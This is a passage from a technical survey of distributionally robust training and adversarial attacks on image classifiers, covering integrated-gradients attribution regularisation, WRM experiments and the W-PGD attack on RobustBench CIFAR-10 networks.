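Averaging this inequality over a coupling extends it to distributions. The function ψ is concave for positive distances, so the average of ψ over all moves is at most ψ of the average distance moved. If that average distance is at most δ, the accuracy of the noisy classifier drops by at most ψ(δ). This bound holds for the p = 1 ball and therefore for every p-Wasserstein ball of the same radius. It requires no smoothness assumption and no γ, and it limits the error rate directly.

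With s = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 8.0 percentage points, so a noisy classifier with 85% accuracy on the original data keeps at least 77% under every such shift. At δ = 0.25, the guaranteed accuracy is about 65%. One noisy copy of each test image is enough to estimate the original accuracy. With 10,000 independent test images, the estimate is at most 1.5 percentage points too high with 99% confidence.

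For small δ, the maximum drop is about 0.4δ/s, so more noise gives a stronger guarantee. But more noise also makes the images harder to recognise and lowers the accuracy from which the drop starts. Kumar and colleagues use the same argument for colour shifts and changes of brightness, with random transformations in place of pixel noise and a distance that measures the size of the transformation. In each case the guarantee applies to the randomised classifier, so it holds after deployment only if the user keeps randomising the inputs.

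## Theorems that add an attribution distance

The guarantees so far limit how much a perturbation can raise the loss. A network may still classify a perturbed image correctly but rely on different pixels than it did for the original, which matters if a pathologist checks a diagnosis against a map of the important pixels. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that very small perturbations can rearrange such a map without changing the prediction. In response, *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adds a term to the training objective that penalises changes in attributions, and proves that duality still holds.

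### Integrated gradients

An attribution divides a change in a function's output among its inputs. The gradient at a single point is not enough for this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero and would give x no credit. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the gradient along a whole path. If the path r(t) starts at x when t = 0 and ends at x′ when t = 1, the attribution to input i is

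IGᵢ(x, x′) = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(r(t)) · rᵢ′(t) dt,

where ∂ᵢf is the slope of f in input i. For a straight path this becomes

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x + t(x′ − x)) dt.

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. When explaining a prediction about an image, the path runs from a baseline, often an all-black image, to that image. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the integral.

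Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the change in output:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = f(x′) − f(x).

This follows from the chain rule, because the sum of the integrands is the rate at which f changes along the path. Completeness holds for every path, but the individual attributions can depend on the path. For f = x₁x₂, the straight path from (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives the attributions ½ and −½. A path that goes straight to (0, 0) and then straight to (1, 0) gives zero to both inputs, because f stays at zero while each input moves.

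Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because it treats interchangeable inputs alike. They also claim that only path methods satisfy completeness and three other axioms. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) show that this claim is false if it refers to paths that never double back, since paths that do double back satisfy the same axioms, but that adding another axiom makes it true. They also cite Lerma and Lucas, who found other single-path methods that satisfy every axiom on the original list. The straight path is therefore a reasonable convention, but the axioms do not require it.

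Some researchers use the word attribution for the influence of training examples on a prediction, which is a different problem from dividing a change in output among pixels. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) bounds how far estimates of this influence can shift when the training distribution moves within a Wasserstein ball.

### One coupling for two distances

Chen and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the loss, with the label held fixed. Their attribution distance between an example z = (x, y) and its perturbed version z′ = (x′, y) is

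d_IG(z, z′) = s( IG(x, x′) ),

where the size function s turns the vector of attributions into a number. The main choice is the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute attributions. One can also attribute the change to the units of a hidden layer, because a path through the inputs traces out a path through that layer.

Chen and colleagues reject using d_IG as a second transport cost because the two Wasserstein distances may use different couplings. Training would then minimise the ordinary loss plus λ times the largest Wasserstein distance W_{d_IG}(P₀, P) over all P with W_c(P₀, P) ≤ ρ, where λ sets the weight of the attribution term.

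Suppose P₀ puts probability ½ on each of the inputs 0 and 1, and P puts ½ on each of 1 and 2. The transport cost is the squared distance, the budget is ρ = 1, and the loss is x(2 − x), which equals 0, 1 and 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2. With a single input feature, the 1-norm of the attributions is the absolute change in loss.

| Coupling | Average transport cost | Average attribution distance |
|---|---|---|
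| 0 to 1, and 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 2, and 1 stays | 2 | 0 |

The coupling in the top row determines W_c and puts P within the budget. The coupling in the bottom row determines W_{d_IG}. It changes no attribution, but it requires twice the budget. The attacker's only way to reach P within the budget changes the loss of every example by 1, and this change would be harmless according to the objective.

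Chen and colleagues therefore require a single coupling for both quantities:

min over θ of E_P₀[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] + λ · sup over couplings with E[ c(Z, Z′) ] ≤ ρ of E[ d_IG(Z, Z′) ].

Here Z follows P₀, and Z′ may follow any distribution. The attribution term is at least as large as in the rejected version, because the optimal transport plan to any P in the ball is one of the couplings allowed here. The objective belongs to the same family as the coupling problem for TRADES and MART, with J equal to the loss on the original example plus λ times d_IG.

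This kind of objective depends on where each data point moves, not only on the resulting distribution. In the example, an attacker could swap the inputs 0 and 1. The distribution and the average loss would stay the same, but the swap would have an average transport cost of 1 and count as an attribution change of 1.

### Robust prediction as a special case

If s is the plain sum, completeness reduces the attribution distance to the change in loss, ℓ(θ; Z′) − ℓ(θ; Z). For λ = 1 the objective becomes

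E_P₀[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] + sup E[ ℓ(θ; Z′) − ℓ(θ; Z) ] = sup E[ ℓ(θ; Z′) ],

with both suprema over couplings within the budget. The original loss cancels because Z follows P₀ under every coupling. A distribution has a coupling within the budget if it lies in the Wasserstein ball, so the right-hand side is the worst average loss over the ball. This is Proposition 4 of Chen and colleagues, and it holds for any path and any layer. If λ lies between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives a weighted average of the ordinary loss, with weight 1 − λ, and the worst loss, with weight λ. With an uncertainty set in place of the ball and λ = 1, it gives the objective of Mądry and colleagues.

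The sum is not a metric, as Chen and colleagues point out. It is negative whenever the loss falls, and opposite attributions cancel. The loss ½(x₁² − x₂²) shows both effects for moves that start at the origin. (Adding a constant would keep the loss positive without changing any attribution.)

| Move | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Sum | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
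| (0, 0.2) | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |

The move (0.2, 0.2) leaves the loss unchanged because the two inputs have equal and opposite effects. If each input may change by up to 0.2, the worst sum is 0.02 and the worst 1-norm is 0.04. This gap depends on how we measure the moves. Under the squared Euclidean cost, the 1-norm is half the transport cost in every direction, and the sum equals the 1-norm for a move along x₁ alone. Both regularisation terms are then ρ/2, so cancellation does not lower the worst case.

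For any move, the three simplest choices of d_IG are in a fixed order:

ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x) ≤ |ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)| ≤ Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x, x′)|.

Taking the loss itself as the layer gives the middle quantity. Chen and colleagues use the left inequality to show that an objective with the absolute change in the loss is an upper bound on the robust prediction objective. The full chain gives the same guarantee for the 1-norm. With λ = 1, the exact value of the attribution objective is at least the worst average loss in the same ball. But the bound can be loose, because the 1-norm also penalises perturbations that improve the prediction. For example, if a perturbation lowers the loss on a misclassified image from 3 to 0.1, its attribution distance is at least 2.9.

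At small radii, the 1-norm and the sum have nearly the same effect. A short move v has attributions of about vᵢ · ∂ᵢℓ. An attacker who wants the largest sum gives every vᵢ the same sign as ∂ᵢℓ, so no attributions cancel and the sum equals the 1-norm. When distance is measured by the Euclidean norm or the largest pixel change, both terms therefore grow like δ · Υ, the gradient penalty in the first-order expansion. Chen and colleagues have a related result for uncertainty sets, in which their objective becomes the input-gradient penalty that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992 if a single gradient at x replaces the integral and s is a suitable power of the 1-norm. To first order, robust prediction training therefore already controls the 1-norm of the attributions, and the attribution term has a separate effect only where the loss curves within the radius.

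The 1-norm is not always a metric either, because it can violate the triangle inequality. For f = x₁x₂ and straight paths, the distance from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is 1, but the distances from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (1, 0) are both zero. The duality theorem does not require the triangle inequality.

### The penalised form

As in WRM, a penalty parameter γ can replace the fixed budget. Define the attribution surrogate

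ψγ(θ; z) = sup over z′ of { d_IG(z, z′) − γ c(z, z′) }.

Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues is the counterpart of the penalty identity:

sup over all couplings of E[ d_IG(Z, Z′) − γ c(Z, Z′) ] = E_P₀[ ψγ(θ; Z) ].

The proof is the same as for the ordinary surrogate, because each example's best destination still does not depend on the other examples. The theorem assumes that leaving an example unmoved gives zero transport cost and zero attribution distance. It also requires a measurability condition, which holds if d_IG is continuous and the transport cost is convex with closed level sets. As before, this condition is unnecessary when the training set is finite.

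Training then minimises the average of ℓ(θ; z) + λψγ(θ; z). If s is the sum and λ = 1, this expression is the robust surrogate φγ of Sinha and colleagues.

By Theorem 2, for every budget ρ > 0 there is a penalty γ ≥ 0 such that all optimal parameters for the penalised problem are also optimal for the problem with budget ρ. The published proof omits a term in its three central lines. One can restore it by starting from the ball version of the duality result, in which the worst expected attribution distance for fixed parameters is the minimum over γ of γρ + E_P₀[ψγ(θ; Z)].

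Let θ* be optimal for the budget problem and let γ* be the price that attains this minimum for θ*. Let θ′ be any parameters that are not optimal, with their own best price γ′. Then

E[ℓ(θ′)] + λ(γ*ρ + E[ψ_γ*(θ′)])
≥ E[ℓ(θ′)] + λ(γ′ρ + E[ψ_γ′(θ′)])
> E[ℓ(θ*)] + λ(γ*ρ + E[ψ_γ*(θ*)]).

The inequality ≥ holds because γ′ is the optimal multiplier for θ′, and the strict inequality holds because θ′ has a higher budget objective than θ*. The term λγ*ρ appears in both the top and bottom lines, so it cancels, and θ′ is worse than θ* in the penalised problem with multiplier γ*. No such θ′ can be optimal for that problem, which proves the theorem.

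The γ′ρ in the middle line does not cancel, so the chain can fail without these terms. Suppose two models have one-dimensional inputs, linear losses and the squared-distance cost. Model A has an ordinary loss of 0.2 and a slope of 3, and model B has an ordinary loss of 0.45 and a slope of 1. For slope k, the attribution surrogate is k²/(4γ). With ρ = 0.04 and λ = 1, the budget objective is 0.80 for A and 0.65 for B, so B is optimal, and its best γ is 2.5.

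| Line of the proof | With γρ | Without γρ |
|---|---|---|
| Model A at γ = 2.5 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Model A at γ = 7.5, its own best price | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Model B at γ = 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The values must fall from each line to the next. Without γρ, the value rises from 0.50 to 0.55 between the last two lines. The comparison that matters is between the top and bottom lines, and the top value is larger in both columns.

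Theorem 2 gives no way to choose γ, because γ* depends on the solution. It also does not guarantee that training at a fixed γ gives the best model for the resulting radius. At γ = 7.5, the penalised objective is 0.50 for model A and about 0.48 for model B, so training selects B. The achieved radius is then ρ̂ = 0.0044, as in the earlier example with slope 1. At that radius, the budget objective is 0.40 for A and 0.52 for B, so A is the better choice. The same numbers apply to WRM because the attribution distance here is the absolute change in loss and the losses are linear.

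### One-layer networks

In a one-layer classifier with labels y = ±1, the loss has the form g(−y w · x), where w is the vector of weights. The logistic loss has g(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, give the attributions in closed form. For a move v = x′ − x,

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)) · wᵢvᵢ / (w · v),

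so each input's share of the change in loss is its share of the change in w · x.

Theorem 3 of Chen and colleagues concerns the uncertainty-set version of the objective, in which each input coordinate may change by up to ε. If g is differentiable, non-decreasing and convex, s is the 1-norm and λ = 1, the attribution objective equals the objective of Mądry and colleagues. On each example both equal

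g(−y w · x + ε‖w‖₁),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Chalasani and colleagues report the same equivalence.

This is because the 1-norm of the attributions is the product of Σᵢ|wᵢvᵢ| and the average slope of g between its old and new arguments. Changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss maximises both factors. The average slope is largest because this change raises the argument of g as far as possible and g is convex. The resulting attributions are all positive, so their 1-norm is the increase in loss.

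For logistic regression with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the worst move is (−0.1, 0.1). It raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.403, with attributions of 0.060 and 0.030. The move (−0.1, −0.1) gives attributions of 0.056 and −0.028, which partly cancel, so their 1-norm of 0.084 is three times the increase in loss. That is still below the worst move's 1-norm of 0.090. Attributions in one-layer models can cancel in this way, but never at the worst point.

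The reasoning extends to Wasserstein balls if the transport cost depends only on the size of each coordinate's change and the inputs can take any value. In any coupling, reversing the sign of every coordinate change that lowers the loss leaves the transport cost unchanged and does not reduce the 1-norm of the attributions, which then equals the increase in loss. For one-layer models, the distributional attribution objective with the 1-norm and λ = 1 therefore equals the worst average loss over the ball.

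Convexity is essential because the two objectives can otherwise differ. Suppose g levels off for very wrong predictions. Moving an example on the flat part can then raise its loss only a little but lower it a lot, so its largest attribution change may come from a move that corrects the prediction.

Chalasani and colleagues also explain why adversarial training of one-layer models tends to give sparse attributions, in which only a few inputs matter. Suppose a centred feature is independent of the others given the label. Let a be the average product of the feature and the label, multiplied by the sign of the feature's weight. If adversarial training can change each input coordinate by at most ε, the average change in the magnitude of a nonzero weight in one step is at most a positive factor times a − ε. For example, if a is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the weight shrinks on average, and smaller weights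 give smaller attributions. The theorem covers only a single training step, so it doesn't describe the final weights.

The sparsity result depends on how one measures perturbations. With a limit on each coordinate, robustness penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours weights of exactly zero. The squared Euclidean cost, which WRM normally uses, penalises the Euclidean length of the weights, which shrinks them but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends the coordinate-limit result to two-layer ReLU networks, where adversarial training with small ε acts like a penalty on the 1-norm of the input gradients. For deeper networks, the equality in Theorem 3 has no known counterpart beyond the first-order approximation.

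### What the attribution distance measures

d_IG attributes the change in loss from x to x′. Chen and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much attributions change between Z and Z′, but someone who reads attribution maps would take that to mean a different quantity, a comparison of the maps of x and x′ from the same baseline b.

Path integrals add up when one path continues another. If the path from b to x′ runs through x, then

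IG(b, x′) − IG(b, x) = IG(x, x′),

and d_IG is the size of the difference between the two maps. With straight paths, x has to lie on the line segment between b and x′, which an adversarial perturbation will hardly ever satisfy. Otherwise, the equality holds only for special functions, such as sums of functions of one input each. Chalasani and colleagues start from the difference between two maps and replace it with IG(x, x′) because the two are intuitively "not too different". They give no bound on the error.

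The error can be large in either direction. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂), for which integrated gradients from the origin give all the credit to the smaller input. At (1, 1.001), the attribution map gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, and at (1.001, 1) it does the reverse. The 1-norm of the difference between the two maps is 2, the largest possible for non-negative maps that each sum to 1. But d_IG is only 0.001, because the path between the two inputs is short and the slopes along it are moderate. An attacker could therefore reverse the explanation completely with almost no effect on the training objective.

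The opposite error occurs when f = x₁x₂, the baseline is the origin, and the input moves from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9). Each input has an attribution of 0.5 before the move and 0.495 after it, so the attribution maps differ by 0.01 in the 1-norm. The attributions along the move are 0.095 and −0.105, which gives d_IG = 0.2.

The minimum of two inputs can be written with one ReLU, as x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁), and its attribution map jumps where the inputs are equal. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which integrated gradients are not Lipschitz in the input, so a tiny change to an image can change its map disproportionately. For single-layer models, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) relates the stability of attribution maps to the curvature of the activation function and the size of the weights. In these models, d_IG depends on the average slope along the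 move, so a loss with gentle slopes and sharp bends has a low attribution distance even though its maps are unstable.

Also, the attribution maps people look at usually explain the score or probability of the predicted class, but d_IG is based on the loss. When a network is almost certain of the correct label along the whole path, the cross-entropy is nearly flat, so d_IG is close to zero even if the pixels behind the class score change completely.

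*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general framework for training robust attributions. It recovers the 1-norm objective of Chen and colleagues as a special case by using each original image x as its own baseline. The map of x is then all zeros, since there is no change to attribute between x and itself. *FAR*'s own training objectives use a shared all-zero baseline and penalise a low correlation between the maps of x and x′.

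The distributional objective could also include the difference between two attribution maps. The 1-norm of IG(b, x′) − IG(b, x) is zero when x′ = x, so the duality argument applies to any finite training set. The components of this difference again sum to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x) by completeness, so the reduction to robust prediction still holds for the sum, and the upper bound still holds for the 1-norm. The 1-norm distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, but it can be discontinuous for ReLU networks, which makes the worst perturbation harder to find.

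### Finding the worst attribution change

The search in WRM is reliable when the penalised loss is concave in x′. If the size function is the sum, the penalised attribution distance differs from the penalised loss only by the constant ℓ(x), so the search is reliable under the same condition.

It does not carry over to an attribution distance that is never negative. Let

h(x′) = d_IG(x, x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖²

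and suppose that h is concave. Since h(x) = 0, concavity provides a vector p such that h(x + v) ≤ p · v for every move v. Since d_IG is not negative, h(x + v) ≥ −γ‖v‖². So p · v ≥ −γ‖v‖² for every v, and for very short moves in all directions this is possible only if p = 0. Then h is never above zero, the best move is to stay at x, and ψγ is zero. The regularisation term thus vanishes whenever the search is guaranteed to be easy.

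The 1-norm avoids this outcome because it has a kink at x, where it rises linearly in both directions while the penalty grows only quadratically. For a linear loss with slope 3, the function to maximise is 3|v| − γv². For every γ, it has two equally high peaks at v = ±3/(2γ) and a local minimum at v = 0. With n inputs and nonzero slopes, a linear loss produces 2ⁿ peaks of equal height.

Once the loss is curved, the heights differ. Take the earlier regression example, with loss x′², original input x = 1 and γ = 3. The penalised attribution distance is

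|x′² − 1| − 3(x′ − 1)².

It has a peak of 0.5 at x′ = 1.5, where the loss is rising, and a lower peak of 0.25 at x′ = 0.75, where the loss is falling. A search that starts slightly to the left of 1 stops at the lower peak and returns half the true value, even though γ is well above the threshold for WRM. For general γ, the peaks in this example are 1/(γ − 1) and 1/(γ + 1), so the relative error shrinks as γ grows, but the lower peak never disappears.

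When the input is limited to a fixed range, a black pixel can only become brighter, so the kink no longer creates a peak on each side. Pixels between black and white still have both peaks.

The 1-norm equals the largest value of Σᵢ σᵢIGᵢ(x, x′) over all choices of signs σᵢ = ±1. For fixed signs, the function has no kink at x, and a high enough γ makes it concave if the loss has bounded third derivatives and the inputs are bounded. The smoothness condition of Sinha and colleagues is not sufficient because it limits only second derivatives. An exact search would have to solve one problem for each choice of signs, which means 2⁷⁸⁴ problems for an MNIST image with 784 pixels.

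Gradient ascent on d_IG also requires second derivatives of the loss, because the attributions already contain first derivatives. The second derivatives of a ReLU network's scores are zero wherever they exist, and automatic differentiation misses the changes in the first derivatives at the kinks. Ivankay and colleagues therefore use the second derivative of Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, during the search.

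Chen and colleagues prove no convergence result for their training procedure. They note that the penalised distributional objective closely resembles the uncertainty-set version, and they use the latter for the rest of their paper. Their two training methods are therefore pointwise. IG-NORM minimises the average of

ℓ(θ; (x, y)) + λ · max over x′ of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁,

and IG-SUM-NORM minimises the average of

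max over x′ of { ℓ(θ; (x′, y)) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ },

where β ≥ 0 weights the attribution term and x′ ranges over the uncertainty set of x. Both methods search for x′ with projected gradient descent.

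## Attack experiments on predictions

A network's robust accuracy is its lowest accuracy under any permitted perturbation of the test data. A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, but for most deep networks nobody can compute one close to the true value. Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy by attacking the network and counting the predictions that stay correct. This gives an upper bound, because an attack finds one permitted perturbation and a better search may find a more damaging one.

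Each score applies only to the threat model used in the attack, which specifies the exponent p, the radius and the distance between inputs. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by 8/255, the usual limit on the largest pixel change, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, whereas the usual Euclidean limit is 0.5. An accuracy of 67% under the first limit therefore can't be ranked against an accuracy of 84% under the second.

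Scores for different p are not comparable as measures of quality, but they can be used to check the attacks. At equal radius and with the same distance, the p = 2 Wasserstein ball contains the pointwise ball, so robust accuracy for p = 2 cannot exceed pointwise robust accuracy. If a p = 2 attack leaves a higher accuracy than a pointwise attack on the same network, the p = 2 attack has failed to find the worst case.

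### WRM on handwritten digits

The early tests of WRM used small networks and pointwise attacks. In 2017, Sinha and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers and exponential linear units on MNIST. They set γ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image. For comparison, they trained networks against three pointwise attacks in Euclidean distance: the fast gradient method, an iterated version of it, and projected gradient descent. They set the limit ε for these attacks to the square root of WRM's achieved radius, so that all methods trained against perturbations of similar size. Every network, including one with ordinary training, classified at least 99% of the unperturbed test digits correctly.

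The test attacks used 15 steps of projected gradient ascent and limited either the Euclidean distance or the largest pixel change. All the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and WRM made the fewest under both limits. When the other adversarial methods limited the largest pixel change in training instead, WRM only matched them at small training budgets.

At half the earlier γ, about 0.18, the penalised loss is less often concave, and the differences between WRM and its Euclidean rivals became less clear. Compared with rivals trained under a limit on the largest pixel change, WRM still did better on unperturbed digits and under barely visible attacks. It did worse under large attacks, especially those that limited the largest pixel change. This contrast arises partly because Sinha and colleagues matched the budgets by setting the rivals' ε to the average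 largest pixel change in WRM's perturbations. A Euclidean attack concentrates on a few influential pixels, so this ε was relatively large, and training with it made the rivals better at resisting strong attacks but worse at handling weak ones.

These accuracy tests gave every image the same perturbation limit, so they did not directly test the distributional robustness that WRM optimises. Sinha and colleagues came closer with a second measurement, which recorded how far an attacker would move the test digits on average, given a fixed penalty per unit of transport cost. The distances differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and were smallest for WRM. This indicates a flatter loss around the digits, but the measurement favours WRM, which trained on exactly this penalty, and does not count changed predictions.

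WRM takes about as long as other adversarial training, so the radius limits its practical use more than the running time does. Against an attacker with a fixed penalty, each further reduction in the training penalty γ improved the test error by less.

A toy experiment illustrates the role of smooth activations. The task was to classify points in the plane as inside or outside a circle, with a gap between the classes. About 70% of the points lay inside, so a robust boundary should sit towards the outer edge of the gap. WRM moved the boundary further outwards than the fast gradient method did, both with smooth exponential linear units and with non-smooth rectified linear units. The WRM boundary was evenly round with exponential linear units but lopsided with rectified linear units, which would be expected if the search for perturbations fails in some directions.

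### A balancing task with changed physics

Sinha and colleagues also applied the penalty to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program had to keep a pole upright on a cart for up to 400 steps by pushing the cart left or right. During training, an adversary replaced each new state of the pole with a nearby one of lower reward, subject to a penalty of γ per unit of transport cost. They then tested the program on poles with different physical properties.

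| Test environment | Steps with ordinary training | Steps with robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The differences are large compared with the standard errors, which are at most 4.8 steps over 1,000 trials. The robust program also learned faster in the original environment, possibly because the perturbations made it explore more. But it stored its values in a table with 30 intervals for the pole's angle and 15 for its speed, so the result supports the robust objective but is not evidence about neural networks. The changes in physics were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who searched for the most harmful change might have done more damage.

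### An attack with a shared budget

According to Bai and colleagues, even the papers that used distributional threats to motivate their training had measured robustness with pointwise attacks. The gains that Bui and colleagues reported over pointwise training do not fill this gap, because their own training attack stayed nearly pointwise. In 2023, Bai and colleagues therefore turned the first-order expansion into an attack, W-PGD, which repeats three steps:

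1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every test image.
2. Move each image in its steepest direction by α · (‖∇ₓ ℓ‖_* / Υ)^(q−1), where α is the step size and Υ combines the gradient norms of the whole test set.
3. Shrink all perturbations by a common factor if together they exceed the budget δ.

For p = ∞ the exponent is zero, so every image moves by α and the method is ordinary projected gradient descent. Step 3 should use the optimal transport plan between the original and the perturbed images. Finding it for 10,000 images takes too long, so the implementation pairs each image with its own perturbed version. This pairing can only overstate the transport cost, so the attack never exceeds its budget.

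The choice of loss mattered a great deal. In the earlier example with gradient norms 1 and 3, p = 2 and δ = 0.1, the attack moves the image with the larger gradient by 0.134 and the other by 0.045. If the network already misclassifies the larger-gradient image but still classifies the other correctly, the attack wastes nine tenths of its squared budget. Cross-entropy tends to cause this waste because its gradient is large at misclassified images.

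The difference of logits ratio (DLR), a common loss for pointwise attacks, does not solve the problem. Let z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ be the three highest scores and z_y the score of the correct label. For a correctly classified image, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − z₍₂₎) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The DLR loss rises towards zero as the runner-up's score approaches that of the correct label. It is a ratio of score differences, so it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. If the correct label scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5. For a misclassified image the loss is positive and can rise further, so the attack still uses some of its budget on that image. Bai and colleagues replace DLR with a rectified version, ReDLR, which equals DLR for correct predictions and zero for wrong ones. The gradient at a misclassified image is then zero, and the correctly classified image in the example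 can move by 0.141.

They attacked CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist pointwise attacks. The pointwise scores come from AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses. The table gives average accuracies over the networks for each distance.

| Attack | Largest pixel change, radius 8/255 | Euclidean distance, radius 0.5 |
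|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, pointwise | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W-PGD with cross-entropy, p = 2 | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W-PGD with DLR, p = 2 | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W-PGD with ReDLR, p = 2 | 45.46% | 61.69% |

In the first column, the cross-entropy and DLR attacks fail the check based on the order of the balls, because they leave more predictions correct than a pointwise attack does. Someone who had tried only these losses could have concluded that the networks were safe from attackers with a shared budget. With ReDLR, accuracy falls on average 12 points below its level under AutoAttack when perturbations are measured by the largest pixel change, and 14 points below when they are measured by Euclidean distance.

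### RobustBench networks one by one

Names such as Wang 2023 are RobustBench's labels for networks, made from the first author and year of each network's paper. Most of the networks are WideResNets (WRN), convolutional networks described by their depth and a width factor. The next table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under limits on the largest pixel change. The p = 2 columns come from W-PGD with ReDLR and 50 steps.

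| Network | Unperturbed | Pointwise, 4/255 | p = 2, 4/255 | Pointwise, 8/255 | p = 2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2019, WRN-34-10 | 84.92 | 71.15 | 60.30 | 53.08 | 40.05 |
| Sehwag 2021, ResNet-18 | 84.59 | 72.74 | 64.73 | 55.54 | 46.58 |
| Gowal 2021, WRN-70-16 | 88.74 | 80.08 | 73.27 | 66.11 | 59.34 |
| Wang 2023, WRN-28-10 | 92.44 | 83.10 | 71.42 | 67.31 | 52.03 |
| Wang 2023, WRN-70-16 | 93.26 | 84.90 | 73.95 | 70.69 | 55.17 |

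The larger Wang network is 4.6 points more accurate than the Gowal network under pointwise attacks at 8/255, but 4.2 points less accurate under W-PGD. A ranking by pointwise accuracy may therefore not hold when an attacker's budget is shared across inputs. However, a network can also score higher under W-PGD because its gradients steer the search away from effective perturbations, and later attacks reduced the accuracy of several of these networks much further.

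### Fast bounds on accuracy

A 50-step attack on the whole test set took between 1 and 12 hours on one graphics processor. Bai and colleagues also propose bounds that need only the gradients at the original images and one attack step. They concern the ratio R of the accuracy under attack to the accuracy without it. The upper bound is the accuracy after a single W-PGD step. The lower bound is approximately

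R ≥ (W − V(δ)) / (W − V(0)),

where V(δ) is the worst average loss and W is the average loss on the images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

Turning a correct prediction into a wrong one typically raises the loss by a certain amount, so a small rise in the average loss allows only a few new errors. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy and an average loss of 0.2 on its correct predictions and 2 on its wrong ones, which gives an overall average of 0.38. If an attack can raise this average by 0.09, it can create errors on at most about 0.09/1.8 = 5% of the images. The ratio of accuracy under attack to original accuracy is then at least (2 − 0.47)/(2 − 0.38) = 0.944, which corresponds to 85% accuracy under attack.

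The argument assumes that, for small δ, attacks hardly change the distribution of inputs within the correctly classified and misclassified groups. An image can also cross the decision boundary with a rise in loss far below 1.8. The bound is therefore an asymptotic estimate for small attacks, not a certificate for a particular radius.

Carmon 2019, a network with 89.69% accuracy on unperturbed images, has accuracy bounds of 76.6% and 80.0% under a pointwise attack with radius 4/255. A 50-step attack reduced its accuracy to 77.9%. For the distributional attack with p = 2 and radius 1/255, the bounds are 75.5% and 87.6%, and the attack reduced accuracy to 86.0%. The lower bound is much looser for the distributional attack, even at a quarter of the radius. Across the networks, at p = 2 and radius 1/255, the lower bound on the accuracy ratio is between 0.02 and 0.20 below the ratio measured with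 the attack.

At a pointwise radius of 8/255, the lower bound for some networks exceeds the ratio that AutoAttack found. Those lower bounds are false, because the attack produced actual errors. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the loss, which the first-order formula leaves out. Replacing the formula with a loss found by 5 or 50 steps of W-PGD tightens the estimate but loses much of the speed. The original bounds take 1.5 seconds for 100 images on a WRN-70-16, compared with 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. They are therefore best suited to screening many networks at small radii.

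### Fine-tuning against distributional attacks

Two years later, Bai and colleagues used W-PGD to train five WideResNets that already resisted pointwise attacks. They trained each for up to 20 more epochs, or passes through the training data. The objective was the TRADES version of the coupling problem with p = 2, δ = 8/255 for the largest pixel change, and a weight of β = 6 on the robustness term.

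The attack uses the ReDLR loss, but the parameter update does not, because ReDLR is flat at misclassified images and so provides no gradient for correcting them. The update instead uses the cross-entropy on the original image and a cross-entropy between the network's predictions for the original and perturbed images.

A shared budget is awkward for training in small batches, because the right move for one image depends on the gradients of all the others. The fine-tuning method estimates the overall gradient size Υ from a random tenth of the training data and gives a batch B the budget

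δ_B = δ · Υ_B / Υ,

where Υ_B is the same quantity for the batch alone. A batch with steep losses receives more than δ and a batch with flat losses less. If the parameters stayed fixed and Υ were exact, the squares of the batch budgets would average to δ², so the whole attack would stay within the ball.

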